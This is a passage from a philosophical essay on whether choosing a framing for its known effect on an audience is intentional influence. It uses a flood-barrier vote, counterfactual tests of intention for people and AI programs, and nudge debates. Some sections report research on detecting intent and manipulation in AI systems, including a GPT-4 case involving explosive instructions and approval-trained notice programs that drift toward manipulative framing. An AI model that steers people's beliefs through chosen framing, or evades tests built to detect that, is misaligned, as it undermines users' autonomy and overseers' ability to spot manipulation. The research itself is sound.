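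He added that recognising the speaker's intention must be, for the audience, "a reason and not merely a cause". He imagined a person who blushes whenever he hears a certain grunt and knows that the grunter wants him to blush. Grice did not think the grunt would mean anything, because the blush is outside the person's control. The extra shift seems closer to the blush than to an ordinary belief. A voter can give the failure rate as a reason for keeping the barrier, but could hardly give as a reason that the notice used the word "holds". (A voter who takes the cheerful wording as a hint that the engineers are confident does have a reason, though perhaps a bad one.)

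### Reasons that leave the effect out

An informant can have many reasons for choosing a frame other than the extra shift. The agency may always have put it that way, or a regulation may prescribe the wording. One frame may be shorter, or may answer the question in the words people used to ask it.

Clarity is a less straightforward reason, because making a sentence clear means having an effect on readers: they understand it. This is harmless if the informant judges clarity by whether readers can state the failure rate correctly. But an informant who calls a frame clear because it gives readers a sensible attitude to the barrier is choosing it for the extra shift.

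Sometimes all these reasons favor two frames equally. Frames C and D consist of the same two sentences in opposite orders, so they are equally long and probably about equally clear. The clerk habitually puts good news first, so he would choose C. An informant with no such habit might consult the forecast, toss a coin, or choose the order that feels more natural. Choosing by feel is suspect if she has already read the forecast, because the forecast may be part of why one order feels more natural.

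A tie between two equally brief and clear orders removes the usual alternative explanations for choosing one, though it doesn't prove that the forecast decided the choice. If an informant faces a hundred such ties and nearly always picks the order forecast to win more support, brevity and clarity cannot explain the pattern.

We can ask whether an informant would have used the same frame if its effect had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2026 revision) illustrates this with a man on a crowded train who is on his way to a job interview. He cannot help bumping into people, and he takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but we can still ask whether he would have bumped that passenger if the passenger had been a stranger.

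### "Because of" and "in order to"

That question resembles a common test for intention, which Kamm (2004) states for harmful effects in *Failures of Just War Theory*. A person intends a harm if they would have a reason not to act in a case where acting didn't cause the harm but everything else stayed the same. Otherwise, they merely foresee it. Like Duff's question about failure, this test implies that the partisan intends the extra support and the editor doesn't.

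Kamm does not accept this test, and *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) sets out her counterexample. The hosts of a party want to have fun, but they would not give the party if they had to clean up alone. They foresee that their friends will feel indebted and will therefore help. So they give the party *because* their friends will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. The feeling only removes an objection to something they already wanted to do. Kamm concludes that the hosts do not intend the indebtedness, even though their decision to give the party depends on it.

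The same thing could happen with a frame. Suppose an agency wants to publish a short notice, but short notices usually bring hundreds of worried phone calls, more than it can answer. It then learns that frame A is reassuring enough to prevent the calls. It publishes A because A will reassure people, and would have published nothing if A had alarmed them. Under Kamm's distinction, the agency still may not be publishing A in order to reassure anyone.

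Liao doubts that the distinction matters morally. He imagines that we invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant. We mainly want his company, but we invite him there only because we expect him to insist on paying. We may not have arranged the dinner to make him pay, but we still seem to be taking advantage of him. Similarly, the agency relies on the notice to soothe readers, although it might say that reassurance was never the notice's purpose.

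Liao also gives an example that casts doubt on Bratman's marks of intention. At a party, our mortal enemy asks us to pass the nuts. We notice that they contain something he is deadly allergic to, which he doesn't know, and we pass them. We didn't look for ways to kill him, and we won't try anything else if he doesn't eat any. Yet we clearly seem to intend to kill him. An opportunistic partisan might be like this. His style guide prescribes frame A, he notices with satisfaction that it will save the barrier, and he uses it for that reason, but he would never go to any trouble over the vote. So although the marks are good evidence of intention when they are present, their absence is weaker evidence against it than it might seem.

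One has to find out whether the choice of frame depended on the forecast at all, and what the informant was using the forecast for. The choice depended on the forecast for both the partisan and the agency that wants to avoid phone calls. Testing whether the choice depended on the forecast is easier than testing what the forecast was used for.

### Changing the forecast

Since frame A never fails when forecasts are reliable, Bratman's marks are hard to observe. But we can change the forecast that the partisan sees before he chooses.

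Let π(m | c, f) be the probability that an informant chooses frame m, given content c and a forecast f that lists the expected support under every available frame. The choice is forecast-blind if, with the content held fixed, π is the same for every f. An informant who has read the forecast can still make a forecast-blind choice, as long as the forecast doesn't affect it.

In the flood barrier town, one informant always uses frame A by convention, another picks the frame with the highest forecast support, and a third picks the frame whose forecast is closest to the reference belief of 51%.

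Now mirror the original forecasts around 51%, so that a frame that was 13 points above it is 13 points below, and so on. In symbols, each forecast f(m) becomes 102 − f(m). A third set of forecasts leaves A and B as they were and swaps C with D. (The test and all its numbers were constructed for this report and do not come from an experiment.)

| | Original | Mirrored | C and D swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
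| Forecast for A | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Forecast for B | 46% | 56% | 46% |
| Forecast for C | 58% | 44% | 52% |
| Forecast for D | 52% | 50% | 58% |
| Choice by convention | A | A | A |
| Choice for highest support | A | B | A |
| Choice closest to 51% | D | D | C |

With the original forecasts, the conventional informant and the maximiser both use A. Mirroring the forecasts separates them, because the maximiser moves to B. The third informant stays with D, since mirroring leaves every frame exactly as far from 51% as before. (At 50%, D would fall just short of a majority. Frame B would save the barrier with 56%, but that is 5 points from 51% and D is only 1 point away, so this informant accepts losing the barrier for the sake of accuracy.)

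From the mirrored forecasts alone, the third informant seems to ignore the forecast, as the first does. Swapping C and D shows that the third informant does use the forecast, and does so constantly, but not to help either side. Using a forecast and taking a side therefore need different tests. Any change of forecast can reveal that an informant is using it, whereas mirroring is designed to reveal a preference for one direction.

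An informant can take no side and still be unfair. A sensationalist who always picked the frame *furthest* from 51% would use A with both the original and the mirrored forecasts, because A is 13 points away in each. He would use A in all three columns, just like the conventional informant. We could tell them apart only by exchanging the forecasts for A and B, which would make the sensationalist switch to B. If an informant never chooses at random, a single switch proves that his choice depends on the forecasts, but no finite number of trials proves that it is forecast-blind. An informant who tosses a coin is forecast-blind and may still switch, so we would have to compare how often he uses each frame under each forecast.

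The result also depends on which frames are available. The editor who uses the forecast only to break ties picks A in every column, because A is the shortest. If we offer her only C and D, she picks C with the original forecasts and D with the mirrored ones.

The test is hard to run properly on people because nobody can make the same decision twice with a fresh mind. We would have to show different forecasts to similar people, or follow one person over many notices. For a single notice we have to rely on ordinary evidence, some of which Grice mentions. An explicit plan made beforehand is strong but not conclusive evidence, and so is any obvious purpose the speaker has. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire wants a fire pump, not a bicycle pump. Similarly, a campaigner for the barrier who settles on "holds" probably chose the word for its effect rather than its brevity.

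### Definitions of intention for machines

A computer program is easier to test than a person, because we can run it again with one thing changed. Several researchers have tried to define intention for programs, mostly by asking what the program would do if a given outcome no longer depended on its choice.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that an agent has a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is by its own lights, and acts to make its expected score as high as possible. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of action a. Let EU(a′, O as under a) be the expected utility of doing a′ instead, but with the outcomes O somehow held at the values that a would have given them. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if O belongs to a set O′ for which

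EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, O′ as under a),

and no smaller set containing O has this property. The maximum runs over a "reference set" of alternative actions. Put simply, once the outcomes in O′ are secure, the agent has no further motive to prefer a.

If the vote would go the same way under either frame, the partisan would have no reason to prefer frame A to frame B, which shows that he chose A to affect the vote. The indifferent editor would still prefer A because it is shorter, so she chose it only for its length.

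Whether an effect counts as intended can depend on the reference set, meaning the alternatives with which the choice is compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend instead of one that pays the same and pleases his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, on Peet's contrastive view, an informant may intend an effect relative to silence but not relative to another frame.

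Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which variables the model includes. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If the model combines them, the same person intends the death. Similarly, if a model treated "short notice with 64% support" as a single outcome, the editor would intend all of it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

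The definition gives a more awkward result for an editor who faintly hopes that the barrier survives. Suppose a short notice is worth 5 points to her and the barrier's survival is worth 1. Frame A gives her both, for 6 points. Frame B would give her 1 point if the barrier survived anyway, and 5 if B were as short as A but the barrier fell. B matches A only if we secure both outcomes, so the smallest set contains both, and the definition implies that she intends to affect the vote. Yet with the mirrored forecasts she would still use A, for 5 points against 1. The definition counts as intended any welcome effect that adds a little to the total, even one that could not have changed her choice. By the same definition, Rozeboom's mother intends to distract her supervisor, though she is merely pleased that her request for a day off will do so.

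Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine this definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, and the same result follows. Their main improvement is to hold an outcome fixed only when the agent's choice affected it. In one of their examples, a recommendation system scores a point whenever a user keeps watching. Under their definition, the system intends the watching its choices cause, but not the "watching" of a user who has fallen asleep with the app on. It can earn the point by matching the user's tastes or by showing addictive content, and it intends the user to watch in both cases, so finding that intention doesn't tell us which method it used.

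Ward and colleagues also propose a version that requires no access to the system's beliefs or goals. Let Γ(M) be what the system does in situation M, and let M* be the same situation with some outcome guaranteed. Leaving aside the requirement that the set of guaranteed outcomes be as small as possible, the outcome is intended if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M*).

The researchers tried this test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", the model hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but kept hinting if the user had said "apple".

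These are single exchanges with no success rates, so they illustrate the method without showing how reliable it is. In another of them, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the name changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

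The mirrored forecasts have an advantage here. Both versions of the prompt would contain a table of forecasts, and only the digits would differ, so neither would alert the model to anything the other didn't. They also give a partisan system a positive reason to switch. If we merely guarantee the barrier's survival, a partisan loses its reason to prefer A but gains no reason to prefer B, and may go on using A. (The proof by Ward and colleagues that their two definitions agree has to assume that an agent doesn't stay put in such ties.)

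Other definitions would count the editor's choice as intentional influence from the start. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Hal Ashton proposes that an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action may cause the result, and has an aim. The aim can be explicit or implicit, and an implicit aim requires only that some other available action was less likely to cause the result. By this definition, the editor directly intends to save the barrier, because she knew that frame B was less likely to save it. The clerk who uses C and the official who uses D also intend to save it, and anyone who uses B intends to lose it. The conclusion of the numbered argument then holds for any informant whose frames differ in their forecast effects.

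Ashton defends the implicit aim as a description of what courts do, since they cannot observe anyone's thoughts. If a person knowingly fires a loaded gun at somebody's head, it is reasonable to infer that they meant harm. The inference is weaker for a writer who prints the shorter of two sentences, because there are many ordinary reasons to do that and hardly any reason other than harm to fire the gun. Ashton also notes that an agent must balance avoiding bad outcomes against doing its task, since a very safe autonomous car might otherwise never leave the garage.

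A companion paper, Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, gives a formula for the oblique kind of intention, which covers side effects and makes no reference to what the agent wants. An agent that intends some outcome by doing a also obliquely intends a side effect if

P(side effect | a) > C or P(side effect | a and the intended outcome) > C,

where C is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. The second condition deals with long shots. Someone who plants a bomb on a plane for the insurance money, knowing that it has only a 1.5% chance of going off, obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because they are virtually certain if the plan succeeds.

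By this formula, better forecasting alone can turn a side effect into an intended one. With a threshold of 95%, an editor who thinks frame A has an 80% chance of saving the barrier doesn't obliquely intend to save it, but one who is 99% sure does, even if the two are otherwise alike. The formula is also very broad. Ashton notes that if the bomber would otherwise have gone shopping, the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping as well. This breadth is fine in a rule about which harms people must answer for, but the formula can't show why anyone chose a frame.

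### When nothing foresaw the effect

So far the informant has had a forecast and may or may not have used it. A frame can also be in use because of its effect even if nobody forecast that effect.

Suppose the town uses a program to print its notices, and the program tries the four frames at random in many districts. Readers can click to approve of a notice, and the program gradually shifts towards the frame that gets the most clicks. Frame A pleases people most, and after some months the program prints nothing else. The program has no model of its readers and its choice is completely forecast-blind, since it uses no forecasts, but it still prints A because of A's effect on people.

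Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe this as a general risk of systems that learn from clicks, approval or viewing time. They say a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, and an intent if it can be understood as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour serves some objective. A system can have the incentive without the intent, because it may fail to learn what its training rewards. An untrained system could also, in principle, behave manipulatively by pure chance, with neither incentive nor intent. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a possible sign of intent is a system adapting its behaviour to keep or increase its influence.

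An agent can be trained by rewarding a result without coming to aim at that result. In the video game CoinRun, a player runs through a level to collect a coin. Ward and colleagues describe an agent that other researchers trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers then put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Training had selected its behaviour for getting coins, but by Ward and colleagues' test it didn't intend to get one. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. So a program whose training rewarded approval may have learned to seek approval, or it may only have learned to say "holds".

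To find out whether a frame was chosen for its effect, we have to change the program's training rather than its forecast. Let g be the way readers actually react during training, and let π_g(m | c) be the trained program's probability of choosing frame m. If π_g changes when we retrain the program on readers with different reactions, the effect is at least part of the reason it chose the frame. If readers had approved of B most during training, the town's program would now print B.

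Whether the program tracks the effect also depends on whether we count its training as part of the system. Suppose readers come to hate A. If the town stopped the training in March, the program will go on printing A. If the training continues, the program will shift towards B within a few months, much as a partisan would after reading a new poll.

This also affects people's excuses. The clerk puts good news first because the agency always has, which sounds innocent, but the agency may have kept the habit because notices that opened with bad news brought complaints, a reason nobody now remembers. In that case, the clerk can truthfully say that the effect played no part in the decision, even though the effect is why the habit exists. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when the systems behave unpredictably. An agency that lets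 complaints shape its wording has a similar responsibility, at least once someone has pointed out that it does so.

### Where the tests go wrong

Any test that removes one reason at a time can fail when someone has mixed motives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He wants both of them dead, and either death would be enough to make him do it. If Rufus's death were guaranteed, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella's were guaranteed, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. By this test, he would intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition avoids this error by considering the case where both deaths are guaranteed, which removes his reason to plant the bomb.

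An informant who would use frame A for its brevity alone, or for the votes alone, is in Louis's position. Mirroring the forecasts will reveal the votes motive only if we first make the frames equally short. Securing several outcomes at once would also reveal it, but would flag the editor with the faint hope as well. It seems best to use both methods and to report how strongly the forecast affects the choice, since a yes or no answer doesn't distinguish a full second motive from a passing wish.

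Vetoes cause the opposite problem. Consider an informant who uses the shortest frame unless it would make the town vote against what careful thought supports. With the original forecasts, she uses A. With the mirrored ones, A would lead the town to reject the barrier, so she switches to B, the next shortest, which would lead the town to approve it. Her choices match the maximiser's in every column of the table. To tell them apart, we could leave the forecast for A at 64% and raise the one for B to 70%. The maximiser would then switch to B, while the informant would stay with A.

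The informant's choice of words depends on the forecast, but it would be odd to hold that against her. Kamm mentions Michael Walzer's view that soldiers must do more than not intend to kill civilians; they must also intend *not* to kill them, and sometimes make sacrifices to avoid it. An informant who refused to look at a forecast of mass panic, so that it couldn't influence her wording, would be failing in a similar duty. If her wording depends on the forecast, that is evidence that the effect mattered to her, but it can matter for good reasons.

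The tests can also fail if the informant knows about them. A partisan who suspects that the mirrored forecasts are false has good reason to stick with A so that his choice looks like habit. He is easier to detect if the altered forecasts are plausible and reach him during his normal work.

Self-deception is more common and probably harder to deal with. An editor who would like the barrier to survive reads the forecast, compares the two sentences, and sincerely finds "holds" clearer. Her own account of her reasons is not much help. Grice observed that when we ask people afterwards what they meant, their answer is sometimes more like a decision about how to take their words than a memory. But the forecast test uses only her choices. If editors who see the original forecasts tend to find "holds" clearer, and similar editors who see the mirrored ones tend to find "overtopped" clearer, then the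 forecasts have influenced their sense of clarity. The test works only if editors see the forecast before they form an opinion of the sentences.

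## Does reliable prediction make control over the audience unavoidable?

The forecast test assumes that an informant who knows what each frame will do can still choose without using that knowledge. Some philosophers think this assumption matters less than it seems, because a person who can predict the effects of every option controls the audience whichever one they choose, and so can't be at fault simply for being in control. They made this argument about cafeterias, but it applies fairly easily to wording.

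### Arranging the food

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein begin *Nudge* (2008) with Carolyn, who directs food services for a large school system. Students tend to choose the food that catches their eye, so the layout affects what they eat. Carolyn could arrange the food to maximise profits, to steer students towards what she thinks is best for them or what they think is best for themselves, or at random. Thaler and Sunstein argue that since the food has to go somewhere and every layout will influence the students, she should pick one that makes them better off.

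Sunstein (2016) makes the same point about shops, menus, websites and governments in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*. Much of contract law, for instance, consists of default rules that apply unless the parties agree otherwise, and inertia often keeps them from doing so. He concludes that public officials cannot avoid nudging.

Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, extends the argument to people who only mean to inform. She retells the lawyer William Simon's story about a client, Mrs Jones, who had to decide whether to accept a plea deal over a minor traffic accident. Simon refused to decide for her. He gave the points for the deal, then the points against, and ended by saying that accepting probably wouldn't have bad practical consequences, "but it wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations,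 but put the disadvantages of a trial last, gave slightly more detail about the remote chance of jail, and left out the remark about justice. Mrs Jones accepted the deal.

Lichtenberg infers that informing people can almost never be separated from nudging them in practice. She argues that this makes nudging permissible, because nobody can have a duty to avoid the unavoidable. But Simon could have avoided the particular influence he had, as his colleague showed a few minutes later.

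Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, argue that defenders of nudging conflate several claims. Paternalism is avoidable, since only two of the four options open to Carolyn, who arranges the food in a school cafeteria, aim at the students' own good. Nudging is avoidable too, because Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as easy to resist, and Carolyn could put the desserts somewhere so inconvenient that her influence no longer qualified. A setting will inevitably affect people somehow, but critics of nudging don't deny that.

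### One will imposed on another

The critics object to deliberate influence. Douglas's *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* quotes Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They say this applies even when people's choices would have been just as flawed without the shaping. Till Grüne-Yanoff similarly argues that nudge policies are manipulative partly because governments intend them to affect choices. A government can't stop cafeterias from influencing people, but it can choose not to use them for that purpose.

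So the objection isn't mainly about how badly people end up reasoning. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes a passage in which Hausman and Welch distinguish shaping that makes people's decisions more distorted from cases in which the decisions would have been at least as distorted anyway. They still see a difference between planned and unplanned influence in the second kind of case. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby has illustrated the underlying thought with slavery, a much more serious matter than a row of salads. Slavery is wrong not just because the slave doesn't govern himself but because someone else governs him.

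Lichtenberg replies that "imposing" one's will suggests that the other person can't escape, which is hardly true of someone choosing lunch. She adds that if governments refuse to nudge, soft drink and snack makers will go on arranging vending machines to suit themselves. These are reasons to think deliberate influence is mild, or better than the alternative, but they don't show that it is unavoidable.

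### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles argue that someone who can predict an audience's reactions well enough can't avoid controlling that audience. In their version of the cafeteria example, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria and can predict the effects of every layout, including leaving everything where it is. A customer accuses her of manipulating him into eating healthily. She answers that she had to pick a layout and has a fairly good idea how any of them will steer her customers, so she can't be at fault for picking one whose effects she knew.

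Naïve Bill cannot give this answer. After a week at "Heuristics School", he knows the effects of only one layout, and he tries it out as soon as he gets a cafeteria to manage. Ivanković and Moles say the customer has a legitimate complaint against Bill because he could have avoided using this knowledge.

The customer then organises a protest and Carolyn loses her job. The few remaining staff, who don't know what they are doing, happen to set up a layout almost identical to hers. James, who knows as much as Carolyn did, becomes the new manager. He sees what the layout will do and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles think that the customer has just as much cause to complain about James as about Carolyn, even though James didn't arrange the food himself.

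They explain these verdicts by distinguishing two kinds of control. Anyone who runs a cafeteria controls the *setting*, because they can move the food around. Controlling the setting's *effects* also requires knowing how a change will alter what people choose. Bill controls the effects only when he uses the layout he understands. Carolyn and James control them whatever they do, so it makes little moral difference whether they rearrange the food or leave it. The argument is even stronger when there is no existing layout to leave alone, as in a new building. Similarly, a notice about a flood barrier that hasn't been written yet has no existing wording to leave alone.

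Ivanković and Moles separate the form of an influence (whether someone arranged it) from its content (roughly, what it promotes). They think an untouched cafeteria layout is no better for being untouched than one an expert designed, but a customer may still object to what either layout promotes. Ivanković and Moles therefore don't conclude that Carolyn may steer people wherever she likes. On this view, voters could complain that frame A exaggerates the case for the barrier, but not merely that the informant chose a frame knowing its effect.

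The comparison between Carolyn and James is persuasive, but it may show less about intention than it seems to. The word "happily" doesn't explain why James did nothing. He may like what the layout promotes, and would have rearranged the food if it had promoted something else. Or he may just be pleased that nobody has to move the trays, and would have left them alone in any case. In the first case, James seems no better than Carolyn, but he also shares her aim, so the comparison supports the view that acting and refraining are morally close when both effects are predictable. Only the second case tests whether aiming at an effect is morally close to foreseeing it, and there James is easier to defend. Ivanković and Moles acknowledge that these are separate questions, but argue that they largely overlap in the cases they discuss.

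Bill's position is odder. Suppose a partisan has a forecast only for frame A and uses A to save the flood barrier. Like Bill, he could have chosen a frame whose effect he didn't know, so voters can complain that he steered them. He then buys forecasts for the other three frames, finds that A still serves his purpose best, and prints it again. He is now in Carolyn's position, so voters should no longer have that complaint. But his purpose and his words are the same, so it is hard to see how more research could clear him. Ivanković and Moles can fairly say that once he has every forecast, every option has a known effect, but he could still have chosen among the options by length.

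### Having control and using it

Predicting a result doesn't always give someone control over it. If all four frames had a forecast of 64% support, the informant would foresee the result perfectly but couldn't change it. In the original example, support ranges from 46% to 64% depending on the frame, so the informant can decide whether the barrier survives, but can't raise support to 80% or reduce it to 30%. Control therefore requires both the ability to predict effects and a choice between options whose effects differ.

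An informant in that position has control over the vote whether she wants it or not, but she doesn't necessarily use it to get a particular result. The editor, who uses A because it is short, settles the vote but has no will to impose about the outcome. Hausman and Welch word their objection in terms of one agent's will, so it seems to fit the partisan much better than the editor.

Another version of the objection doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, discusses the worry that nudging creates "alien control", meaning relations in which some people *can* impose their will on others. If the problem is that the informant has this power at all, the editor's indifference to the vote does little to solve it, because she could start caring tomorrow. Better forecasts of the audience's reaction then worsen the problem for every informant, however innocent. Schmidt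 argues that governments can avoid alien control if their nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. For the flood agency, that might mean publishing its forecasts and letting elected councillors approve the wording.

### How much the expert has to know

Ivanković and Moles require Carolyn to have a good record of predicting which option a change will promote most and which it will hold back most. She may still make occasional mistakes, overlook some factors, and be unable to put her predictions into numbers. She needs to understand both general psychology and her own customers. In one example, she wants to promote a vegan dish in a community of meat eaters. She puts it in the second most prominent place, because customers might notice she was steering them if it were in the most prominent place, and choose meat in protest.

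Her predictions are also about groups. She can't predict what the disgruntled customer will have for lunch, just as a casino designer can't predict whether a particular gambler will pull the lever again, even though the designer can arrange for most gamblers to lose. The flood informant can't predict individual votes either. At least 18 voters in every 100 would support the barrier under frame A but not under frame B, which is at least 28% of the 64 who support it under A, but nobody knows which voters they are. So each supporter has some reason to suspect that the wording made the difference, but none can say the informant knew it would change their particular vote.

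This limits what we can conclude from the argument about a surgeon and a single patient. Her forecast lets her control how many of her patients consent, but gives her only a chance of affecting a particular patient's decision. VAuroch's claim about Albert was stronger because it concerned predictions about particular people.

In another respect, framing meets the standard rather easily. Ivanković and Moles describe a prison warden who has only two colours of paint, a soothing green and a rousing red, and has good evidence about how each affects the inmates. The warden is no behavioural expert, but with so few options he can't avoid choosing between known effects. A surgeon who must say either that 90% survive or that 10% die is in much the same position. If she knows that the first raises consent compared with the second, she also knows that the second lowers it. Unlike Bill, who had plenty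 of layouts whose effects he couldn't guess, she then has no option with an unknown effect.

Someone with more options may fall in between, such as Ivanković and Moles's Bridget, who can predict what several layouts will do but not what the rest will. They treat inevitability as a threshold that she hasn't reached, since she could still pick a layout without controlling its effects. But she would have to pick one she knows little about, and it might be harmful. They accept that the case for avoiding control gets weaker as the number of predictable and useful options grows. This seems right, since it would be strange to reward Bridget for choosing blindly.

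### Ways of giving up control

Prediction makes control unavoidable only when the person who can predict the audience's reaction also makes the choice. An organisation could prevent this by keeping experts out of jobs that involve choosing the layout, or by picking the layout at random. Ivanković and Moles concede that this would work in some cases, but they expect serious drawbacks, because people would lose useful guidance and nobody would be in a position to rule out a harmful layout. Knowledge of behavioural science is also spreading, and they cite Kalle Grill's point that a rule against considering behavioural effects would be hard to monitor.

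The flood agency could keep its forecasts of readers' reactions in one office and have someone in another write the notices. The writer would then have no control over the effects, but it is less clear whether the agency's director would. Ivanković and Moles say that an official is in Carolyn's position if she employs people who can make the predictions, has access to their knowledge and can tell them what to do. By that standard, the director would have control even if she chose not to read the forecast. Separating the offices would remove her control only if she could not get the forecast, or could not change the notice once she had it.

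Ivanković and Moles also suggest in a footnote that artificial intelligence might eventually eliminate the role of the choice architect. But a program that predicted what diners would eat and arranged the food accordingly would have much the same control as Carolyn, and so would anyone who could read its predictions and overrule it.

Another proposal is to make the audience harder to influence. Gregory Mitchell argues that such influences affect people only if they fail to overcome them, and that asking people for their reasons can reduce framing effects. Ivanković and Moles reply that people can't reflect on everything, so some influence will always remain. Their example is Jeff, a high school senior who reads the cafeteria's warning posters and follows their advice for several days, then stops noticing them when he gets busy with exams and his social life. For a highly predictive informant,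 asking voters to think about their reasons is another choice about what to put in the notice. If she knows that adding this request would cut the gap between A and B from 18 points to 5, she has to decide whether to reduce the gap.

### In what sense is intention forced?

Blumenthal-Barby comes close to the conclusion of the numbered argument in a remark from *Good Ethics and Bad Choices* (2021), quoted by Ivanković and Moles. She says that once behavioural science shows how settings affect choice, "intentionality is forced, in a sense", because the people who arrange those settings can no longer easily claim not to have known the effects, and they still have to arrange them somehow.

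These reasons show that a knowledgeable person has to choose knowingly, but not that she has to aim at the effects of her choice. So she seems forced to intend those effects only in Bentham's oblique sense, in which a person intends whatever she foresees as likely. The editor already admits to intending them in that sense.

Ivanković and Moles call choosing with reliable foresight "akin to intending" and say that it "downplays" the moral significance of the difference between intending and foreseeing, but they don't say by how much. They leave it to their opponents to show that the difference affects what is permissible. In support, they cite Joshua Knobe's finding that people often treat foreseen harm like intended harm, and they offer two readings of Blumenthal-Barby's remark, either that intending and foreseeing become morally close or that they become hard to tell apart. Suppose Carolyn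 promotes food with added iron, which benefits most customers but endangers those with haemochromatosis, a disorder in which iron builds up in the body. If she ignores the danger, an observer may be unable to tell whether she intends the harm.

The second reading concerns evidence, which isn't always so poor. If Carolyn would be relieved to hear that nobody had fallen ill, she didn't intend the illness, though she may still be seriously at fault for ignoring it.

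So the paper gives little support to step 4 of the numbered argument, the claim that whoever decides on an effect intends it. If Ivanković and Moles are right, the truth of that step matters less, because an informant who merely foresees an effect is in nearly the same moral position as one who intends it. They use this to reach the opposite verdict from VAuroch's. Both start from the thought that a good predictor has no option without a known influence, and neither verdict depends on what the predictor was trying to do. VAuroch concludes that she always manipulates, while Ivanković and Moles conclude that nobody can reasonably accuse her of manipulation just for having steered people.

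Because Carolyn could foresee the effects of her choice, she can't say that she didn't know the salads would sell, but she can say that she couldn't avoid knowingly promoting something. Bill doesn't have even that excuse. It covers only the fact that Carolyn made a choice with known effects, not her choice of this layout over the others or her reason for choosing it.

It may also not apply to the partisan. In another footnote, Ivanković and Moles allow that intention might matter when someone inflicts a harm *as a means* to a good result, but they say that none of their examples involves this. The partisan's case may well involve it. If leading voters away from their considered view harms them, he is using that harm as a means, even if keeping the barrier is best for everyone.

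### If the passenger could foresee every bump

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to the inevitability argument with the story of a man who bumps a rival off a crowded train. Jostling is unavoidable on a crowded train, but that doesn't justify a deliberate shove. Likewise, the fact that people can't escape unintended influences doesn't by itself make it legitimate to influence them on purpose.

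This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a particular influence is permissible because some influence is inevitable. It less obviously answers Ivanković and Moles, because ordinary passengers can't predict whom they will bump. Suppose instead that the man on the train knows, for every place he might stand, whom he would bump and what would happen to them.

If he could stand somewhere harmless but chooses the place that sends his rival out of the door, inevitability doesn't excuse him. But Ivanković and Moles can agree that he acts wrongly simply because of the harm to his rival, since missing an interview is far worse than getting an elbow in the ribs. The original story is a weak test of intention for the same reason, because the deliberate bump is also the most harmful one.

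To test intention alone, we have to make the harms equal. Suppose the man will knock exactly one person out of the door wherever he stands, and whoever it is will miss something equally important. Now he has Carolyn's excuse, and nobody can object merely that he chose his place knowing someone would be knocked out. Compare two men who take the same place. One has a bad knee and needs the handrail there, and the other wants to get rid of his rival. The rival suffers the same loss from either man, but he would probably resent the second more. Some philosophers would say the second man wrongs him, and others would say the resentment is a judgement of the man's character, not of what he did.

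Even if that question is left open, a man's reason for standing where he does on the train matters in practice, because it affects whom he will harm later. The man with the bad knee will stand by the handrail tomorrow, whoever happens to be next to it, so over a year he will do a little harm to many people. The man who looks for his rival will do so again, and will do a great deal of harm to that one person. An editor's reason for choosing a frame matters in the same way. An editor who always uses the shortest frame will sometimes help one side and sometimes the other, unless brevity happens to favour a side, while a partisan will help the same side every time. A hundred notices from the partisan will probably be worse than a hundred from the other editor, even though a single notice may not be.

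The reply that accidental influence differs from deliberate influence is weaker when a speaker can predict how the audience will react to every framing, because no effect is unforeseen. It still applies to a speaker who uses the fact that some influence is unavoidable as an excuse for choosing the reaction he wants.

### A spray that makes people want vegetables

Douglas tests a related defence of nudging, the claim that a nudge wrongs nobody because it only replaces existing influences with others of the same kind. He imagines a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air, giving anyone who inhales it a mild desire for the flavours typical of vegetables. The spray is visible and people know that some cafeterias use it, but most customers never consider that this one might.

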